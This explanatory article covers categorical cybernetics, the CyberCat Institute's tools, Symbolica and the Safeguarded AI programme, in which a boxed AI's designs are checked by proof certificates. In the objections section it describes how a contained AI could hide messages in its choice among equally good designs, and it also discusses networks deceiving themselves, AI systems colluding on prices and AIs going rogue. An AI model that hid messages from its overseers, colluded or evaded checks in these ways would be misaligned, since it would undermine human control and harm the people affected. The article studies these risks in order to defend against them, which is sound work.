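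Cybernetics is only part of what the Mathematically Structured Programming Group does. Neil Ghani, one of its founders, works on open games and machine learning and supervised Gavranović's thesis. The group also includes specialists in programming languages and logic, among them Conor McBride, who works on dependent types. Their expertise probably helps explain why so much of the programme's software uses Haskell and Idris, two functional languages with strong type systems. The group is still recruiting in the area. Clovis Eberhart, who co-wrote the work on model checking with string diagrams, joined in September 2024, and Hedges took on a new doctoral student in January 2025.

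The programme depends on very few people, as the work on dependent optics shows. Hedges, Capucci, Gavranović, Rischel and Dylan Braithwaite spent two years trying to combine optics with dependent lenses, and announced so many false solutions that "we solved dependent optics!" became a running joke. Hedges writes on the CyberCat Institute's blog that they did eventually solve it, but by then they no longer had the energy between them to write the paper.

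In October 2025 Hedges began to publish the solution as a series of posts, starting with part II because part I was too hard to write. The post rebuilds ordinary optics from pairs of maps whose backward half can't use anything from the forward half, together with a costate for every map from X to X′. The smallest category that contains both is the category of optics. Dependent optics require pairs and costates that play the same role when types vary. Hedges left finding them for later posts, and he was still unsure how the solution relates to Vertechi's. By February 2026 the blog had not reached the main theorem, so readers had to rely on talks to check it.

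### The CyberCat Institute

Hedges and others started the CyberCat Institute as a network of researchers in 2022 and incorporated it as a non-profit in 2024. Its members wanted to make collaboration between disciplines easier than it is in a university. The institute describes itself as based in the EU and "neither academic nor startup".

In 2023 members of the network turned the Open Game Engine, their program for analysing games, into a company called 20squares, which then provided the CyberCat Institute's seed funding. The institute calls 20squares profitable and lists two more technologies that were becoming businesses in 2024: a pricing engine with an international airline as a client, and a new approach to quantum cryptography with "significant venture funding". It planned to spin off one or two ventures a year. It doesn't state how much any of the three businesses earned or raised,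 so we can't tell how successful they are. It also doesn't explain how the cryptography relates to optics.

Governance is central to the institute's mission, but its published work on the subject is at an early stage. In 2024 the institute held a workshop in Edinburgh for about equal numbers of social scientists and category theorists. One topic was why groups find it harder to organise themselves as they grow, a problem that the political economist Elinor Ostrom studied. According to the CyberCat Institute's *Mathematics for Governance Design* (2024), the mathematician Matilde Marcolli agreed that compositional game theory could plausibly help to model such situations.

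The institute's blog published at least fifteen posts between April and October 2024, but only three between June 2025 and February 2026, all by Hedges. Blog posts are a poor measure of research, and the members may have been busy elsewhere, since the institute gives its spin-offs priority over its own growth.

### The Open Game Engine

The Open Game Engine is a Haskell library for building games from parts and checking whether a given set of strategies is an equilibrium. Its main definition contains two functions:

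- play takes the players' strategies and returns an optic;
- evaluate takes the strategies and a context, meaning what comes before the game and what follows it, and returns an assessment.

In the published theory, the assessment is either true or false. The engine instead returns a record for each decision, with the move, the payoff, the best available move and its payoff, and what the player could and couldn't see. If Alice defects and Bob cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theory's assessment is "false" because this is not an equilibrium. The engine's records would also show that Alice got 5 and could not have done better, while Bob got 0 and could have had 1 by defecting.

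The engine can also train players, as Hedges explains in the CyberCat Institute's *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* (2025). The programmer makes `evaluate` return a payoff instead of true or false. An optimiser then adjusts the strategies to increase the payoff. Composing the optics already carries the value estimates backwards, as in value iteration. The optimiser runs outside the open-games code, where programmers can use faster ways of storing the numbers.

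Hedges first used the engine this way in 2019, to reproduce a model of a social dilemma from environmental economics. He recalls that the program "almost melted my CPU". Philipp Zahn and a colleague later built a more robust version for a study of whether pricing algorithms learn to collude. They connected the engine to RLlib, a Python library for reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Open Games* (Karachalias and van der Silk, 2022) describes an integration of the same two libraries that lets games written in Haskell use Python's training tools.

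When Hedges wrote the 2019 program, no theory explained why it worked. The founding paper and the paper on value iteration explained it over the next few years. It counts in the theory's favour that it explains a trick programmers had found by experiment, although they could use the trick without the theory.

The engine has had some practical uses. In 2022 the CyberCat Institute published an analysis of a simplified staking protocol for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. (In staking, participants lock up money that they can lose if they break the rules.) By June 2025, Hedges and his colleagues had spent six months on a more ambitious project, a pilot study of how an airline should change its ticket prices over time when its competitors are doing the same.

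The market suits compositional modelling because it includes connecting flights. A passenger who flies from Glasgow to Athens through Amsterdam takes a seat on both flights, so a change in the price of one affects demand for the other. The modeller can model each flight separately and then connect the models.

Training the airline's policy against a fixed competitor is ordinary dynamic programming, with strong guarantees of convergence. Few guarantees remain if both airlines learn at once, though Hedges says the method usually works well in practice. He expected the compositional model to outperform traditional ones because of the connecting flights, but he gave no figures for prices, revenue or accuracy. The institute lists the airline as a client, but a pilot study doesn't show that the airline sets real fares this way.

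Hedges thinks category theory's only contribution here is to bring compositionality to a new subject. After that, he says, it "exits the picture" and the remaining work is economics and computer science.

### A language of optics

Users of the Open Game Engine write in Haskell, which has no built-in notion of running backwards. Hedges is therefore designing a language in which every program is an optic. According to the CyberCat Institute's blog, people would write in a surface language roughly like Python, and a compiler would translate it into a kernel language that follows the category theory as closely as possible.

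The kernel is a substructural language, meaning it restricts how a program may copy, discard or reorder its variables. Most languages allow all three freely, but optics also cover settings such as quantum processes, where copying is impossible. By the fourth post in the series, Hedges had an interpreter that could run very simple differentiable programs forwards and backwards. He used it partly to show how "horrendous" (the word used in the CyberCat Institute's summary) the kernel is to write in. The surface language and an optimising compiler were still to come.

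A practical language also has to handle programs that pass functions around as data. In February 2026, Hedges and Gavranović worked out how backpropagation should treat such programs. Suppose a program creates the function f(b) = ab for some number a, and later calls it at 2 and at 5. If the gradients passed back to these two calls are 1 and 3, the backward pass collects them as a list of pairs, (2, 1) and (5, 3). When it reaches the point where the program created f, it uses the list to compute the gradient for a, which is 2 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 17. The method was already known, but Hedges thinks the derivation, which involves essentially no choices, may be new.

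If we can compute a gradient for a whole function, we could make the function itself the parameter and train it directly, without designing a neural network, but the learner would memorise its examples and learn nothing about other inputs. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent would lower f(2) by 0.1 and f(5) by 0.3 and leave f unchanged everywhere else. To generalise, the learner would need to represent the function with a limited set of parameters, such as a neural network, which brings us back to ordinary deep learning. Hedges concludes that the idea "sounds like it should revolutionise machine learning, but then doesn't". He still thinks it could make networks easier to program, although a fast version would probably need new low-level software.

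Other members have written smaller programs with lenses. A post by the CyberCat Institute (2024) builds a neural network in which the types record the size of each layer, so the compiler rejects a layer with three outputs followed by one with four inputs. Other posts use lenses for compilers, web servers and user interfaces. One treats a type checker as an optic that sends the parts of an expression forwards and receives their types, or error messages, in return. Gavranović wrote a library in Idris for arrays of numbers, including non-rectangular ones, and used it to implement transformers. He called it a proof of concept, and most of the other programs are also demonstrations.

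### Symbolica

The largest documented investment in category theory for machine learning went to Symbolica, a company founded by George Morgan, a former engineer on Tesla's driver-assistance system. Fortune (2024) reported that the investor Vinod Khosla first gave Morgan $2 million to show that category theory could be useful in AI.

Gavranović and Paul Lessard, who led Symbolica's research, gave a different account in a comment on Baez's *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists* (2024). They said that the company began in about 2022 with a plan to make learning more efficient by hypergraph rewriting, which replaces parts of a network according to rules. That plan failed, and the company switched to categorical deep learning in late 2023, just after Gavranović had finished his thesis. It then closed a funding round of $31 million. They attributed the investors' interest partly to this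 research and partly to a separate text model that the company's engineers were developing.

Symbolica then advertised for category theorists in Britain and Australia. It also hired Dominic Verity, a category theorist at Macquarie University, as its "director of symbolics" (Baez and Gavranović, 2024, *Symbolica*). Morgan told VentureBeat that the company's main aim was a general description of how to generate architectures, rather than a model.

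The five posts that Symbolica listed from December 2025 to March 2026 differ in kind from its earlier publications. They all concern Agentica, a framework that lets language models made by other companies solve problems by writing and running code. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reports a score of 85.28 percent on a public set of visual reasoning puzzles, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 350 lines of Python. Its *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an unverified score of 36.08 percent on a set of interactive games, where the same model scored about 0.25 percent without the framework.

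These are large gains if they hold up, but they come from giving an existing language model better tools, so they don't show whether a categorical architecture works. In mid-2026, Symbolica's *Neural + Symbolic* page still described a "non-LLM categorical architecture" for writing provably correct programs. It also said that the company had not solved the problem and that "success is not guaranteed", and it pointed readers to Agentica for the first steps. Gavranović's joint post with Hedges shows that he, at least, was still working on the mathematics in 2026.

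### Topos and the wider field

The Topos Institute, which has offices in Berkeley and Oxford, works on applied category theory in general. Brendan Fong and David Spivak founded it after writing *Backprop as Functor* with Tuyéras, and Fong is now its chief executive. Its closest link to categorical cybernetics is Spivak's work on polynomial functors, since maps between these functors are dependent lenses.

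Topos researchers also study control without starting from optics. Corfield (2026), in *Oxford Seminar / Categorical systems theory*, proposed to discuss how inputs regulate a system's behaviour. His starting points were recent papers that divide an autonomous system into an agent and a controller, and the categorical version of Lyapunov's theorem by Ames and colleagues. The Topos Institute puts much of its effort into CatColab, a program for building formal models together. It released two new versions of CatColab in the first half of 2026, and in October it advertised a two-year research post in Oxford.

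Applied category theory, the field around these groups, is much larger than the programme. Wolchover (2026), in *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?*, counts more than 100 mathematicians who have taken it up since John Baez called for "green" mathematics in 2011. They work on subjects such as databases, quantum computing and epidemics, often without using optics. The two communities overlap. Cruttwell co-chaired the programme committee for *Applied Category Theory 2026* (2025), the field's annual conference, and the committee included Bryce Clarke, who helped to classify profunctor optics, and Evan Patterson of Topos.

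Wolchover's article in *Quanta Magazine* gives a fair picture of the wider field's progress. Her main example is StockFlow, the epidemic software that Baez helped to develop. It lets specialists build parts of a model separately and join them, and it keeps track of whether a number is a count of people, doses or dollars. Nate Osgood, an epidemiological modeller who works on it, teaches it to his students, but other epidemiologists have yet to take it up. Applied category theorists have made even less progress in climate science, where models already run and rebuilding them would take years before anyone benefited. Amar Hadzihasanovic, a category theorist in Tallinn, calls this a challenge the field always faces.

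Applied category theorists may gain users more easily where no established tools exist. Capucci and Hadzihasanovic are now trying to do so in Safeguarded AI, a British government-funded programme on whether people can trust AI to run systems such as power grids.

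## How this mathematics is supposed to make AI safer

Mathematicians in and around categorical cybernetics have suggested four ways in which their work could make AI safer. It could clarify what agency and control are, help people prove that an AI's designs are safe, build guarantees into neural networks, or help people design markets and institutions in which AI agents take part. In all four cases, there are several steps between the mathematics and a safer system. The work on proofs has by far the largest budget.

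### Clearer concepts of agency and control

People who want to keep an AI under control need to know what "control" means. If mathematicians could define agency, control and similar concepts precisely, safety researchers could state their problems in those terms, solve some of them, and apply the solutions to real systems.

In May 2021 the Topos Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does mathematical research on the safety of smarter-than-human AI, held Finding the Right Abstractions, a three-week online summit of safety researchers and category theorists. Scott Garrabrant presented finite factored sets, which split a set of possible situations into factors and can sometimes be used to prove a causal relationship from statistical data alone. St. Clere Smithe proposed structures that might describe an agent's desires and actions.

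According to Joseph Hirsh's *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*, a safety researcher would often propose a problem and a category theorist would reply by questioning its concepts. When safety researchers wanted to control AI, for example, category theorists asked whether a thermostat controls a room's temperature or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh sympathised with such questions, but in most of the conversations he heard, the category theorists did not explicitly try to provide tools afterwards. He hoped they could do for control what mathematicians had done for sets. After Russell's paradox showed that not every description defines a set, mathematicians adopted explicit rules for building sets. Hirsh suggested a second summit to test whether any of the new abstractions were good for the job.

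The summit's clearest link to later work is through people. The organisers gave participants a video of David Dalrymple and Jaan Tallinn discussing where category theory might help AI safety. Dalrymple later became the first director of Safeguarded AI. *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025) records that this programme funded a team with three of the summit's lecturers, Spivak, David Jaz Myers and Sophie Libkind. The summit may have helped bring this about, but the people involved could also have met in other ways.

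The conceptual work continues in agent foundations, a field that looks for the right definitions of agents and concepts. In *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View* (2026), a Category Theory Zulip discussion started by a user called Moby-Dick, Jonty Male says that the field increasingly uses tools from applied category theory. Researchers can now use results such as the good-regulator theorem to answer the question about the thermostat, but only once an observer has chosen a goal. An engineer with a newly trained network doesn't know the network's goal, so the weakest step is turning a definition into a test that she could run.

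### Proofs about what an AI designs

Safeguarded AI has £59 million from ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The plan doesn't require anyone to prove that a powerful AI is safe. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple compares such an AI to uranium, which is dangerous but useful inside a containment vessel. The plan has five steps:

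1. People, with help from AI, write a world model, which is a mathematical description of the surroundings in which a system will work.
2. They write a specification, which states what the system may and may not do, for example as a limit on the probability of harm.
3. A powerful AI, cut off from the outside world, designs the system and produces a proof certificate, which is evidence that the design meets the specification.
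4. A small, trusted program checks the certificate.
5. If the check succeeds, people use the design. The AI that produced it stays in its container.

Suppose the AI designs a controller for a reservoir. In the world model, this controller makes the water level fall by a metre each day with probability 2/3 and rise by a metre with probability 1/3. The dam overflows at 10 metres above normal. The specification requires that, if the level starts 3 metres above normal, the chance of an overflow before it returns to normal is below 1 percent.

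A suitable certificate is the function V(n) = 2ⁿ/1024, where n is the number of metres above normal. Its average value on the next day is

1/3 × 2V(n) + 2/3 × V(n)/2 = V(n)

so on average V never rises. It is also never negative, and it equals 1 at an overflow, so the chance of an overflow can't be greater than V today. At 3 metres, V is 8/1024, or about 0.78 percent, and the design passes. (The exact chance is 7/1023, about 0.68 percent.) Finding V takes some ingenuity, but checking it takes one line. Mathematicians call a quantity whose average never rises a supermartingale. For systems that are too complicated for a formula, researchers train a neural network to supply the function.

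The proof applies only to the model. If heavy rain actually makes a rise as likely as a fall, the chance of an overflow from 3 metres is 30 percent, and the certificate does not show this. The proof also covers only what the specification mentions, so it does not rule out a controller that prevents every overflow by releasing the water onto a village downstream. The weakest steps are therefore the first ones, in which people write down what the world is like and what they want.

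### What the category theorists were funded to build

The 22 theory projects listed on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page shared the task of defining languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and certificates. They were intended to produce a single definition as long as a dissertation. Few of the many modelling languages engineers already have can handle everything in a power grid, which combines continuous currents, switches that are on or off, random demand and perhaps a neural network.

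The proposed common framework is the double operadic theory of systems, set out in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Myers and Libkind, 2025). *Safeguarding via category-theoretic systems theory* (Corfield, 2025) placed it at the centre of the approach. "Operadic" refers to joining several systems into one, as when three reservoirs and their canals form a water network. "Double" refers to a second kind of arrow, which compares systems instead of joining them. It might relate a detailed model of a reservoir to a coarse one that records only whether the level is low, normal or high.

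If each coarse model correctly simplifies a detailed one, the joined coarse models also need to correctly simplify the whole detailed network. Suppose each of three reservoirs has 1,000 possible levels in the detailed model and three in the coarse one. The detailed network then has a billion combinations of levels, while the coarse network has 27. If the coarse network includes every possible behaviour of the detailed one, a proof that the coarse network never reaches a dangerous combination also covers the detailed network.

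Very little of Safeguarded AI uses learners or optics as such. Lenses can appear within the double operadic theory, since machines with inputs and outputs are lenses and so are the ways of wiring them together. But learners and parametrised optics describe how corrections change a network's weights, and a certificate normally concerns a controller whose training has finished. Checking the certificate depends only on what the network does with the weights it has.

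The programme nevertheless employed several people from categorical cybernetics. Capucci received a grant for a logic of specifications. Hedges and Ghani worked with the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, which ARIA funded to develop a programming language for category theory.

### The change of plan

In November 2025 Dalrymple narrowed the theory and cancelled the machine learning. Myers had been expecting to combine the formalisms of many teams, which Baez called a huge job. Baez reported in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), on his blog Azimuth, that all but a few of these teams had left the main project and could now do whatever they wanted. The remaining parts were software for programming with concepts from category theory, the double operadic theory, and some example applications. Baez warned that his account might contain errors. Leaving the main project didn't always mean losing a grant,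 since ARIA marks 15 of the 22 theory projects as active and seven as closed.

ARIA had also planned to give £18 million to a non-profit that would train AI to use the new tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary models would soon acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved the money to the tools instead.

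ARIA then shifted the programme's applications from power grids and supply chains to cybersecurity. It had meant to demonstrate a safer alternative to general access to powerful AI, assuming that companies might not make high-risk models openly available, but concluded that progress had proved this assumption wrong. Dalrymple had handed the programme to Nora Ammann by the end of April 2026, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026).

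The second *Safeguarded AI* programme thesis, by Ammann, appeared in May 2026. The first aimed to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers". Ammann considers timely international agreement less likely now and aims instead to make society more resilient. She wants fleets of AI agents to produce verified software and models, and humans to audit the specifications. The agents would share a database that can reject new entries submitted without a proof. She compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, on which most databases are still based.

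Ammann still bets on "categorical and diagrammatic foundations". Her examples of diagrams include circuits, string diagrams and Petri nets (which show how events use up and produce resources), but not lenses, optics or learners. She treats a neural network as a continuous function with extra structure that software can exploit.

Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to set out the full theory in a document of about 300 pages, due by September 2026. After leaving his post, Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that he still expected it to be published that month. He also said that nobody could try out the tools for world models yet, and that useful ones should exist by the end of 2027, when the programme finishes. On 4 September 2026, ARIA opened a new call for teams to build verified security software in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking what they build.

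### Preferences that training can't change

Safeguarded AI checks the designs an AI produces but doesn't change the AI itself. Hedges would like to build guarantees into the network. He proposed this in the CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences* in March 2024, soon after the position paper on categorical deep learning. A layer with suitably shared weights respects a symmetry whatever values the weights take. Hedges wants a network that similarly acts on its designer's preferences whatever it learns. He sees this as a first line of defence that would complement supervision of the finished system.

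Some guarantees of this kind are easy to build. Suppose a network controls a 2-kilowatt heater, and its last step converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, which sets the fraction of full power. However the network is trained, the heater can't use more than 2 kilowatts. But this only limits the network's action, while a preference concerns the state of the world, such as keeping the room below 30 degrees. Whether 2 kilowatts can heat the room past 30 degrees depends on the weather and the windows.

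To guarantee the preference, one would have to prove that

- for every setting of the weights, the network chooses actions that it predicts will keep the room below 30 degrees;
- its predictions are accurate enough;
- the number it uses as the temperature still measures the temperature after training.

Hedges would begin with the relationship between preferences, which actions optimise, and the loss, which training optimises. He mentions softmax as one place where they meet. Softmax makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its score, so a low score makes an action rare but doesn't rule it out. If a safe action scores 0 and a harmful one scores −5, the network still chooses the harmful one about 0.7 percent of the time.

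Hedges expects the world model to be the hard part, because an agent with incomplete information can act only on its internal picture of the world. He also worries that an agent might deceive itself. In the example, the network could satisfy the first condition by learning to underestimate the temperature. People could write the world model by hand, as Safeguarded AI intends, but Hedges is more hopeful about learning it through provably accurate reinforcement learning. Proving accuracy would require convergence results, which his construction with Rodríguez Sakamoto sets aside.

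The proposal contains no architecture, theorem or experiment, and Hedges had no funding for it at the time. His one technical hint is that preferences should be coalgebraic because they concern a network's output, whereas geometric symmetries concern its input. The later papers on categorical architectures, described earlier, build in logic or composition rather than preferences.

### Rules for markets with AI agents in them

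AI agents can also cause harm together even when each does what its owner wants. Designers could try to prevent this by using the CyberCat Institute's tools to model a market or an institution as a game built from parts. They would attach agents to the game's ports, work out what the agents will do, and change the rules if the result is bad.

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, but let the players be two shops, so that cooperating means charging a high price and defecting means charging a low one. Two separate maximisers both choose the low price, which is good for customers. Now suppose both shops use the same AI system, which maximises their total profit. It acts as a single agent and sets both prices high. A regulator who fines each high price can calculate how large the fine must be:

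| Fine per high price | Both high | One high | Both low | The system's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 2 | Both high |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | One high |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | 2 | Both low |

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption about the agents. A regulator who modelled the shops as separate maximisers would see no need for a fine. Real AI agents may also pursue something other than profit, communicate in ways the model leaves out, or keep changing their behaviour without reaching an equilibrium. The study of colluding algorithms addresses this problem most directly, because it trains the agents instead of assuming an equilibrium. The institute's work on staking and airline prices tests the method as economics, so it provides little evidence about whether the method makes AI safer.

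Safeguarded AI has a related problem, because one specification may have to represent many people who disagree about which risks are acceptable. Ammann wants to draw on social choice, mechanism design and bargaining theory to address it. This part of her programme is the closest to the CyberCat Institute's interests.

### Objections and replies

Most of the published argument concerns Safeguarded AI. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Dalrymple for The Cognitive Revolution, worried that a world model only moves his uncertainty "from one place to another". Dalrymple replied that scientific theories are much simpler than engineering designs, so thousands of scientists, with help from AI, could audit the theories that matter for infrastructure even if nobody could follow the design or its proof. He added that the model needn't predict everything. It couldn't forecast the weather 15 years from now,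 but it might support a proof that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1 percent. This reply works better for the physics of a power grid than for its customers, because we have no comparably simple and accurate theory of how people respond to a new tariff.

Dalrymple limits the tasks the AI is given to deal with the specification problem. In the strictest version, the AI may solve only problems with a single correct answer. If eight designs for a face mask meet a specification equally well, the AI can hide a three-bit message in its choice among them, and with a million designs it can hide about 20 bits. He would therefore add perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest shape, and require a proof that only one design is best. He guesses that tasks accounting for 5 to 12 percent of GDP could have such specifications, which would still leave most of what people want from AI outside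 the method.

Scale is a problem because proofs about software have usually become much harder to produce as software grows. The main precedent is HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a helicopter. Ammann expects AI to take over the search for proofs while the checker stays small.

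Composition could also help through what engineers call assume-guarantee reasoning. In the earlier example, two coupled systems each halve their state and add c times the other's. If c is 0.4 and both states start between −1 and 1, each stays in that range as long as the other does, because 0.5 + 0.4 is less than 1. Together, these two conditional statements imply that both states stay in that range for ever, without any analysis of the pair as a whole. With c = 1 the sum is 1.5 and the argument fails, correctly, because the states can then grow without bound. Ammann's reading list includes a 2026 paper by Capucci and Myers that brings this kind of reasoning to Lyapunov functions, so some of the programme's mathematicians are now working on the stability questions that the theorems about optics leave open.

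Labenz also doubted that many small proofs would add up to a safe society. In response, Dalrymple proposes verifying narrow but useful properties, for example that an automated factory can make protective masks and nothing else. This would let people use a powerful AI to prepare for a pandemic, but it wouldn't stop somebody else from running an unverified factory.

The main problem for the original plan is the speed of AI progress. In 2022 Dalrymple expected the work to take five to ten years, but he now says it would already have to be ready to prevent the deployment of a dangerous superintelligence. The plan also depended on every developer with enough computing power adopting the method or an equivalent one, which he no longer considers politically feasible. He now expects many AIs to be well aligned and some to go rogue, and wants the aligned ones to use the tools to prove things to each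 other and cooperate in defence. This gives up much of the box's appeal, which was that nobody had to trust the AI inside it. Ammann's version depends less on trust, because a checker can reject a bad proof whoever wrote it, but she lists it as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

Finally, the tools may make AI more capable in general, which is partly intended. ARIA plans to open-source them so that the leading AI companies can use them to train models that are better at formal reasoning. Dalrymple calls this a win-win. Better provers would make the tools more useful, and a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests because a proof must cover every case. However, a model that learns to prove firewalls secure may also get better at finding insecure ones.

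Baez decided not to take part. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), he describes his "profoundly mixed emotions" about the project and says that mathematics he uses for modelling epidemics helped to inspire the double operadic theory. A commenter, Colin Rust, argued that people who aim at safety are at least more likely to promote it than people who aim at capabilities. Baez agreed, but replied that category theorists can also stay out of AI altogether. Capucci answered that category theorists work at a level of abstraction where nobody can exclude harmful uses, and that withdrawing would waste the resources society has given them. He would rather encourage good applications and be politically active. His argument supports taking part in applied work generally, but whether these particular tools will help defenders more than attackers is an empirical question. The contests between ARIA's builders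 and attackers can settle it only for the software they test.
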